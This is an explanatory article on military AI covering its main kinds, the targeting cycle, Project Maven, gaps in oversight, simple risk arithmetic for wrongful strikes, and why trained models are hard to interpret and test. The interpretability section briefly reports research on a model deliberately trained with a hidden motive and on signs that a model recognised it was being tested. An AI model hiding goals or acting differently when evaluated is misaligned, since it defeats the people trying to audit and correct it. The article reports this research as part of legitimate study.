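# Military AI without public oversight: opacity, weak control and the risk of accidents and escalation

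## Military AI and who is supposed to oversee it

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces, for tasks ranging from predicting which aircraft parts will fail to choosing what to bomb. Most of it is software trained on data such as images, radio signals or text to recognise patterns and produce predictions, recommendations or text. Computerised decision aids date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand. Training has since largely replaced hand-written rules, and commanders now use the software's output in the steps that lead to a strike.

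Armed forces keep much of their use of AI secret. Critics argue that this secrecy, combined with software that its developers cannot fully explain, raises the risk of strikes on the wrong people, accidents, and escalation that no government chose. Others, including the current leaders of the US Department of Defense, think adopting AI more slowly than rivals is the greater danger. Much of the dispute concerns oversight, meaning who besides a system's users can examine it, find its faults and make someone fix them.

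### The main kinds of military AI

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people debating military AI should avoid the general term "AI" where they can, because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. For example, an objection to a drone that picks its own target has little bearing on a program that sorts satellite photographs.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, is a long-standing example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects a radar, then dives onto it. Harpy needs very little AI to be autonomous, because it follows a simple rule about radar signals. Newer designs use cameras and trained image recognition. Wood and colleagues separate weapons that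 stay autonomous throughout an engagement from those in which software takes over only for the "last mile", for instance when a drone loses contact with its operator. They treat swarms, in which software coordinates many weapons, as a further case.

An AI decision-support system proposes targets, assessments or courses of action, and a human is meant to approve them. One example is the Israeli military's Gospel, which recommends targets. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that such tools could support nearly any recurring decision that draws on large amounts of mixed data, not only targeting. Some are meant to protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a program by the software company Palantir that searches reports and other unstructured text for signs of civilians near a target.

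Militaries use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for planning and analysis. Analysts can ask them about a battlefield in ordinary language and receive proposed courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude has been used this way on classified US networks, though the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove it in 2026 because of a contract dispute. For general use, the Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, where its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offers staff Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the office's head, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that the platform had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Some of these agents give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

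Public evidence is scarcest for systems near nuclear command, meaning the sensors, computers and communications that leaders would use to learn of an attack and order a response. The best-known example of automation there is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers built in the 1980s, before modern AI. It was designed to let a small duty crew launch a retaliatory strike if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Machine learning would more plausibly be used earlier in the chain, to sort the satellite and radar data behind a warning.

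### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, is the series of steps from finding and identifying a target to approving, striking and assessing it. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six phases. Two accounts show where AI fits: *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, by a retired Army targeting officer.

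| Phase | What people do | Where AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander sets the goals of the operation | Language models help planners read an adversary's intentions |
| 2. Target development | Analysts study enemy forces, propose targets, check them and rank them | Image recognition flags objects in video and satellite pictures; other software merges data from many sensors |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the chance of success | Software ranks the available aircraft and weapons |
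| 4. Decision | The commander approves all or part of the list, and staff assign forces | Software displays the options; approval stays with the commander |
| 5. Execution | Units recheck the target data and strike | Users can send the order through the same software; an autonomous weapon selects its target here |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge whether the strike had the intended effect | Image analysis helps to estimate damage |

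The second phase contains two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, specialists from the wider intelligence community verify the intelligence behind a proposed target. In validation, staff check whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, and they are meant to keep checking until the strike. Both checks take people and time, and AI can produce candidates much faster than people can examine them. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a study by a British defence institute, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets per day, or about one every 29 seconds. That is an ambition, and armed forces need not strike every target they identify, but it suggests how much checking people could face.

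For targets that appear too late for this planned process, the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Operators detect something, establish what and where it is, and keep it in view. In the "target" step, they choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval. Then they strike and look at the result. Legal and human judgement comes in the middle of this sequence, which everyone involved is trying to shorten.

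### Project Maven

The US programme Project Maven brought AI into this cycle on a large scale. The Pentagon founded it in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a software platform that, according to CSIS, gathers feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals onto one map; US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select it, compare nearby aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program.

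The best public measure of its effect comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rate with these figures. The exercises are therefore good evidence that the system saves time and staff, but weak evidence about its accuracy.

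According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command was already using Maven by March, when the Deputy Defense Secretary ordered that it become a "program of record" with its own stable budget line. Stanley told Congress that Maven had over 50,000 users, and credited it and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. CSIS extrapolated a higher figure of roughly 80,000 users from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The gap is a reason for some caution about the company's growth figures.

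### Scale and direction in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole US military to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued the order as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The strategy launched seven "pace-setting projects", including one on swarms and another on AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", which rules out narrower limits set by suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the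 risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system does what people want.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) puts the request for AI-related investment in the 2027 budget at $58.5 billion. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) counts more than 300 AI projects under way. The true number may be higher, because an earlier review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones.

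Hegseth went further on 30 September and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Combatant commands are headquarters that direct forces from all the services, and this would be the twelfth (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It is meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots by making one organization responsible for both buying them and using them in combat (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An interim team, Project Agincourt, is to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers already available if Congress does not act.

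Other countries are moving the same way, though the public record about them is much poorer.

- China's government wrote of a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare in its 2019 defence white paper. Stanley cited estimates that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion into the energy and computing on which AI depends, a figure that covers far more than weapons and that he gave while arguing for more American investment.
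- Israel has used AI for target recommendation, with the Gospel as the best-known case.
- Ukraine produces millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. The American company Clearview AI has offered it facial recognition built on billions of images scraped from the internet, with a reliability that Wood and colleagues call unclear.
- Russia fields an attack drone, the V2U, that Ukrainian military intelligence described in 2025 as able to search for and select targets by itself. The description comes from Russia's enemy, which had captured examples to study.

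### What civilian AI law leaves out

Governments have begun to regulate civilian AI, but they have mostly exempted the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest such law. Article 2(3), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. The legislators' reasons, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, are that defence remains a matter for member states and that public international law suits it better. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplifies how the rules take effect. The exclusion appears to have survived, since Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a software vendor's guide that uses the later deadlines, still lists exclusively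 military AI as outside the Act.

Because of the word "exclusively", a product that serves both a civilian agency and an army stays within the Act for its civilian use. Exempt and covered uses are hard to separate in practice. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, expects difficulty in distinguishing national security, which the Act exempts, from ordinary public security, which it covers.

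The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. Members also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law.

The White House budget office sets the main rules for the US government's own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum safeguards for high-impact uses but does not cover AI that forms part of a "national security system". Federal law defines that term to include systems involved in intelligence work, the command and control of forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. Civilian agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the memorandum exempts the Department of Defense from this requirement.

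The law of war still binds every commander, and the Pentagon has its own directive on autonomous weapons. But military AI has no outside regulator with the right to demand documents and order changes, and the United States has no public list of military AI uses.

### The overseers

Without a civilian regulator, oversight falls to a mixed group, some of them inside the armed forces.

- Commanders see the proposed targets and the evidence for them. US doctrine makes targeting a command function, so they answer for the decision.
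- Military lawyers see the target, the weapon and the expected harm to civilians, and advise whether an attack would be lawful.
- Test offices see how a system performs in trials, ideally under realistic conditions and with the troops who will use it.
- Auditors see programme records and question officials. In October 2026 the GAO reported on ten AI projects, a small part of the more than 300.
- Legislatures see budgets, reports and testimony, some of it in closed session, and can refuse money or change the law.
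- Courts see single cases, such as a prosecution, a claim for damages or a dispute over a contract or a request for records.
- Reporters and researchers see what officials release, what insiders tell them and what witnesses describe at the site of a strike.
- Other states see exercises, deployments and wreckage, along with whatever a government chooses to tell them.

Oversight is independent when the overseer does not answer to the people running the programme, and public when the findings reach legislatures, courts, the press and citizens. A closed committee hearing can be independent without being fully public. A commander's review of a subordinate's target list is neither independent nor public, however careful it is.

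People outside the Pentagon often lack basic facts about its AI work. Project Maven's budget is classified, and the programme has been exempt for years from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, according to a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven in Lawfare, a national security publication. In September 2026 the website of the Pentagon's AI office still named nine officials, including Maven's director. The department then renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to replace "AI" with "SI" in government use, and redesigned the site. By late November the leadership page listed two people. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons, when asked, declined to confirm who was now running Maven.

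## The argument that weak oversight makes harm more likely

Critics argue that secrecy, such as a classified budget or an unnamed director, makes harm such as a strike on the wrong house more likely. Secrecy of this kind does not endanger anyone by itself, so their argument depends on five premises that must all be true.

1. Military AI systems sometimes fail in ways their users cannot predict. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on opaque military systems, argues that many existing ones may never become transparent.
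2. The people who are supposed to catch these failures often cannot. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.
3. Secrecy keeps failures from people who could have them corrected. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of technical opacity and institutional secrecy a "double black box". One result, as Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, summarises her book, is that Congress may not know which incidents to investigate.
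4. Speed and the interaction of rival forces can turn one failure into something larger, such as an exchange of fire between two states.
5. Available controls would lower these risks at an acceptable cost. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), for instance, proposes that governments notify their legislatures of military AI use within 72 hours, with an exception for defensive tools.

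If premise 1 were false and users could tell in advance when a system would fail, ordinary training would teach them when to leave it switched off. Secrecy could still conceal bad decisions, but AI would add little to that old problem.

If premise 2 is false, reviewers catch nearly every bad nomination, and an inaccurate system wastes their time but rarely causes deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some support for this more hopeful view. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did a target-identification exercise with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were better than comparable members of the public at judging when to trust the algorithm, but the exercise was a 12-minute survey, and the result may not hold in a command post.

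If premise 3 is false, insiders with security clearances find and fix faults as well as outsiders would. Military AI might still be dangerous, but more outside oversight would not make it safer. Ding (2024) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Machine Failing*, where he argues that military software causes more accidents when developers hear from its operators only in the last stage of testing, too late to change the basic design. Openness would not necessarily prevent that mistake, and a secret programme could avoid it by consulting operators earlier.

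The argument does not need premise 4. If failures never spread, it still applies to wrongful strikes and accidents, but no longer to escalation. Premise 5 concerns what to do about the danger. Without it, a government could accept the other premises and still reasonably carry on as before, for example because it expects the delay from controls to help a rival more than the controls would help civilians.

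### A simple probability model

The claim that weak oversight "raises the probability" of harm means that the same armed force, using the same AI in the same war, would cause harm more often without scrutiny from outside the programme than with it. Because the claim is about frequency over many uses, a single wrongful strike or quiet year cannot settle it.

A little arithmetic makes the comparison more exact. Let *e* be the chance that a proposed target is wrong, and *m* the chance that human reviewers miss the mistake. The chance that a given nomination ends in a strike on the wrong target is then

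*p* = *e* × *m*.

The chance that a strike does not go wrong in this way is 1 − *p*. Multiplying that figure by itself *N* times gives the chance that *N* strikes in a row all avoid the error, so the chance of at least one harmful event is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The expected number of harmful events, meaning the average over many such campaigns, is *N* × *p*.

Here is an invented example. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of its nominations, and careful reviewers miss a quarter of the wrong ones. Then *p* is 0.5%. Over 1,000 strikes, the force should expect 5 harmful events, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Now suppose that commanders hurry the review, so that it misses three-quarters of the wrong nominations. The software is exactly as accurate as before, but *p* rises to 1.5% and the expected number of harmful events to 15. (Strictly, *p* is a chance per nomination, since careful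 reviewers would reject 15 of the 20 wrong nominations in every 1,000 and leave 985 strikes. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Hurrying the review triples the expected harm, but the chance of at least one harmful event barely changes because it was already close to 100%. In a large air campaign, some wrongful strikes are close to certain under any form of oversight. Hudson (2026) puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500 in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. To have a 50% chance of carrying out that many strikes without an error, a force would need a *p* of about one in 19,500. For wrongful strikes, it is therefore more useful to read the critics' claim as being about how many occur.

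For escalation, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one event, because even one war would be a grave harm. Suppose that each wrongful strike had a 1% chance of setting off an escalation that neither side wanted. The risk would be about 5% after five such strikes and about 14% after 15. Weak review therefore makes escalation more likely by producing more failures, each of which could set it off (premise 4).

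Real values for *m* are hard to find. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the Pentagon's rules for buying software, using an imaginary targeting system as a test case. It finds no fixed step before the execution phase at which anyone must verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. A program manager could follow the process without learning how many errors the reviewers would miss.

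### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each strike as independent of the others. Human errors are somewhat independent, since different people tend to make different mistakes, but software errors often are not. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical copy. A fleet of autonomous weapons could therefore fail less often than human-controlled ones but do far more damage when it did fail.

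In another invented case, a software update has a one-in-20 chance of containing a flaw that causes 100 wrongful strikes before anyone stops it, and otherwise causes none. The expected number of wrongful strikes is 5, the same as with the careful reviewers above, but the chance of any wrongful strike is 5% instead of 99.3%. If the flaw is present, it causes 20 times the expected number of wrongful strikes. An armed force could install several such updates, see nothing go wrong and mistakenly conclude that its process was safe.

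The risk depends on *p* and also on how much harm a flaw does before a person can stop it. CNAS compares Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, with HARM, an American anti-radar missile that a crew fires at a known or likely target. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty sensor, Harpy would have many more chances to find something it should not hit, and its crew might be unable to call it back.

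The two factors in *p* are also not independent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The review found that people made more of these errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves the rate of wrong nominations from 2% to 1%, but reviewers grow so confident in the software that they miss 60% of the errors instead of 25%. Then *p* rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the strikes get slightly worse even though the software has improved.

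Reviewers can also introduce errors, which the model does not include, so adding human judgement does not always make a process safer. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

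### How much learning matters

So far the risk per strike has stayed constant, but in practice people may find out what went wrong and fix it. Premise 3, on secrecy, matters mainly because secrecy can slow this correction. Suppose two forces both start with the careful reviewers of the first example. One reports its errors to people who can correct them, and its error rate falls by 40% after every 1,000 strikes. The other hides its errors, and its rate falls by only 5%. These percentages are also invented.

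| Strikes | Expected harmful events, errors reported | Expected harmful events, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Second 1,000 | 3.00 | 4.75 |
| Third 1,000 | 1.80 | 4.51 |
| Fourth 1,000 | 1.08 | 4.29 |
| Fifth 1,000 | 0.65 | 4.07 |
| Total | about 11.5 | about 22.6 |

The force that hides its errors ends up with about twice as many harmful events. There is no difference in the first round, but by the fifth the gap is more than sixfold. Oversight that works through learning therefore does little to protect the first people bombed, and it may do little in a very short war. It also helps less if the system keeps changing. The Pentagon's plan to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release could introduce new errors before anyone has understood the old ones.

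The best evidence on whether a gap of this size is realistic comes from the war in Afghanistan, before the current generation of AI. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by the US Joint Staff's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis division, reports that the international force there had reliable figures on civilian casualties only from 2009, the eighth year of the conflict. Tracking helped commanders see why the incidents happened, and they changed their guidance and training. The civilian casualties caused by the force fell, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in the force's own losses. An article in War on the Rocks by a participant in the reforms puts the fall in civilian deaths at 69% by 2012. That figure is not a rate per operation, so changes in the amount of fighting may explain some of the fall.

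This is good evidence that tracking errors helps, but weaker evidence that publishing them does, because the tracking was internal. Some of the pressure to start it did come from outside, from Afghanistan's president and from press reports of high-profile incidents, and the War on the Rocks article describes human-rights advocates working on the recommendations with the commander's staff. The study also found that what US forces had learned in Iraq about shootings at checkpoints and around convoys did not appear to reach Afghanistan.

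Hathaway and Khan (2024) give a less flattering account in *"Mistakes" in War*, based on the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, which Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon. They conclude that errors were far more common than officials acknowledged, and that some were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from its mistakes. Among other problems, units often investigated themselves. So an armed force can have a large internal archive of its mistakes and still behave much as the right-hand column of the table describes.

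The Pentagon has since weakened some of its systems for learning. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that it cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work. Software could make assessments faster, but it would still need records to base them on.

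### When AI makes strikes safer

None of this shows that a strike is more dangerous with AI than without it. People also choose wrong targets, and if the AI's nominations are sufficiently better than theirs, that can make up for a weaker review.

Write *e*_A and *m*_A for the error rate and the share of missed errors when AI nominates the targets, and *e*_H and *m*_H for the same quantities when human analysts do. AI lowers the risk per strike whenever

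*e*_A × *m*_A < *e*_H × *m*_H.

The hurried review misses 75% of wrong nominations. If reviewers in a slower, all-human process miss 25%, the AI has to be wrong less than a third as often as the analysts to be safer. With the AI wrong 2% of the time, the two processes are equally risky when analysts are wrong 6% of the time. If analysts are wrong 10% of the time, their process has a *p* of 2.5%, and the AI, at 1.5%, is safer even with the hurried review. If analysts are wrong only 4% of the time, their *p* is 1% and the AI makes things worse.

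Hathaway and Khan's findings suggest that the human error rate is high. They also suggest that software might help with two recurring problems, target misidentification and failure to notice civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) argue that the debate has concentrated on preventing indiscriminate AI and has neglected how AI could protect civilians. Their research organisation, CNA, analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and sorted the causes into 12 pathways to find specific problems that AI might solve (CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes the method). A program that warns reviewers about a family in the building would lower *m* directly.

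Four numbers determine whether a fielded targeting system is on the right side of the break-even point. Armed forces do not generally publish them, so outsiders cannot tell either way. Even insiders can tell only if someone measures the errors that the review missed, which requires finding out after the strike who was there.

### Risk per strike and total harm

AI can make each strike safer and still increase total harm if it leads to many more strikes. Suppose human analysts support 1,000 strikes, each with a 1.5% risk of a harmful event, and AI halves that risk to 0.75% but allows 3,000 strikes in the same period. The expected number of harmful events rises from 15 to 22.5. In general, if AI multiplies the number of strikes by *k*, expected harm rises unless the risk per strike falls to 1/*k* of its earlier level or lower.

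In Somalia, both the number of alleged US strikes and the share with reported civilian casualties rose after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, compared the periods before and after for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. According to a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven's arrival. In the two years after, it documented 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

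If the number of deaths per strike had stayed at its earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

Not all of this can be attributed to Maven. Shortly before its introduction, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. These changes would likely have raised both the number of strikes and the risk in each one, even without AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate Maven's effects from those of the rule changes. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence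 that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. This is a fair reading of the numbers and a more limited claim than saying Maven caused the deaths.

Supporters of military AI can reasonably reply that more strikes may sometimes reduce total harm. A force that finds more of the enemy's launchers may end a war sooner, or may avoid a ground assault that would kill more civilians than the strikes did. We would then need to compare whole wars fought with and without AI. This is harder than comparing strikes, and a lower risk per strike is not enough to show that AI reduces the total harm of a war.

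### Three claims about military AI

People on both sides often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that military AI is dangerous is a comparison between using it and not using it. Whether the claim is true depends on the break-even condition and the number of strikes. The Somalia figures are relevant to this claim, if they are relevant at all.

The claim that unaccountable military AI is more dangerous compares the same system with and without good oversight, so it can be true even where AI is safer than the alternative. In the example above, analysts who were wrong 10% of the time gave a *p* of 2.5%. AI gave 1.5% with a hurried review and would give 0.5% with a careful one. The AI is safer than the analysts even with a hurried review, but a careful review would avoid two-thirds of the remaining harm. The claim can also be false where military AI is very dangerous,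 if the overseers would make no difference. Patel asks whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate information about these systems even if they receive it. If they do not, sending them reports will not change *e* or *m*.

One argument holds that unaccountable military AI is illegitimate whatever the risk, because citizens are entitled to know how their government decides whom to kill and somebody must answer for any wrongful death. A working paper from the Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015) describes a related worry that a failure of an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control could leave an "accountability gap". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has cautioned that concentrating on this gap leaves out much of the potential for accidents. Accidents and gaps in accountability can each occur without the other, because a weapon can malfunction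 even when a commander is clearly responsible for it, and a reliable weapon can kill people in circumstances that no official ever has to explain.

Error rates cannot refute the claim that secret military AI is illegitimate, but the claim has other difficulties. Democracies already keep many military matters secret and let elected leaders and legislators with access to classified material oversee them on the public's behalf. Anyone who makes the claim has to explain why that arrangement is not good enough for military AI, or accept that independent oversight conducted in secret would meet the objection.

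## Why AI systems are hard to understand and to test

A military AI system is technically opaque when its developers and users cannot say why it gives an output or predict when it will fail. Even an overseer with every security clearance may be unable to predict these failures. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) treats these as two questions, whether a system does what people expect and whether they can understand why it does it.

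*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes two degrees of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the time or skill, for example because developers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing the previous version. It is opaque in principle if no amount of time would help. Wood and Rebera think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

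An opaque system can still be dependable. Trained software has read handwritten postcodes for decades, though nobody can say exactly why it reads a particular mark as a 7. Software that programmers wrote by hand, and that engineers can read line by line, can still fail badly. The American Patriot air-defence system ran on such software. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO traced the failure to a rounding error in the computer's timekeeping, which had grown to about a third of a second after 100 hours of continuous running, enough to make the radar search the wrong area.

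A system can be complex without being opaque. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* probably could not have followed the workings of their Aegis combat system, but according to Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, nothing in it was opaque in principle. An engineer with the code and enough time could have worked out what it would do with any given input.

### Written rules and trained models

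Many autonomous weapons already in service, including Harpy, follow written rules. Wood explains that the guns protecting ships from missiles pick out threats mainly by speed and heading. If such a gun fires at the wrong aircraft, an engineer can look for the rule responsible and change it.

Developers train an image-recognition model on pictures that people have labelled, rather than writing a rule for what a tank looks like. A training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's answers match the labels. Anyone with access can read the weights, but no single weight stands for a turret or a gun barrel. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises one leading hypothesis, that a language model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and each unit helps represent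 many of them.

Training can also produce shortcuts. If most of the training pictures of missile launchers show them on dirt tracks, the model may respond partly to the track, and it will still do well in any test that uses similar pictures. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons in testing, and that the same logic may later produce a disastrous answer.

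### What interpretability research can tell a user

Interpretability researchers try to establish what happens inside a model between input and output. Their best evidence comes from changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal pattern that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The explanation passed a test it could have failed, but explaining the answer to one short question took a great deal of human work.

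Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that needs less of this work. One copy of a model turns an internal state, which is a list of numbers, into a short English description. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and the two are trained to make the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals. In one trial, auditors looked for a hidden motive that the company had deliberately trained into a model. They found it 12–15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% without it. The tool also found signs that Claude recognized it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

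The descriptions can be false. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object more fundamentally that a successful rebuild does not show that the description is true. It shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the internal state, much as a case number identifies a patient. Apparent signs of test awareness, for instance, might only reflect the artificial formatting of benchmark questions.

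*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves mathematically that if an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both readable and completely faithful to its behaviour. The proof allows for readable explanations that are nearly faithful, and these might be good enough for many purposes, but it does not establish how faithful they can be.

Most interpretability methods require expert users and direct access to the weights, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), so an army that rents a closed commercial model would need its supplier's help. A common way to explain an image-recognition model's answer is a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced it. Wood cites a case in which a model's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", both made from the same photograph of a dog, looked remarkably similar. A hurried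 analyst could easily take either map as a good reason to trust the output. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports a similar problem with two methods for explaining language models, which looked plausible under standard tools and failed only when researchers added further controls.

Interpretability methods can now help developers find tendencies across many outputs, and with enough effort they can sometimes explain a single one. But analysts cannot yet use them to verify, in the time available before a strike, why the software drew a box around a particular truck.

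### How fielded models fail

A good test score shows how well a model performs on inputs like those in the test. Wood points out that developers cannot train a model on every object from every angle in every kind of weather, and even a modest change in the input can reduce its accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it pictures of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, while reporting 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong", and a user who relied on its confidence score would have had no warning of the errors.

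Enemies will also look for inputs that a model handles badly. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a US military research project whose engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of the eight. A human sentry would presumably have noticed a moving box. An enemy that finds a trick like this can reuse it until the other side realises what is happening.

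An AI system can work as intended and still produce a bad result because its information is wrong. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and the databases used to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old location. No AI was involved, but software using the same databases could have proposed the same target much faster. An outdated record also led to the 2026 strike at Minab in Iran. Errors in training labels do more lasting damage. If analysts repeatedly label farm trucks as military vehicles, the model will learn to do the same. UNIDIR warned in 2025 that poor or biased data could make military AI unpredictable and lead to violations of international law.

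Conventional software can also have the problem CNAS warned about, that identical copies share the same flaws. The Patriot's clock error affected any battery that ran the same software for long enough, however good its crew was. Engineers could at least find the faulty arithmetic, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A trained model may have no faulty line to correct. Engineers can retrain it with more examples, but then they have to check whether the new version has introduced errors elsewhere.

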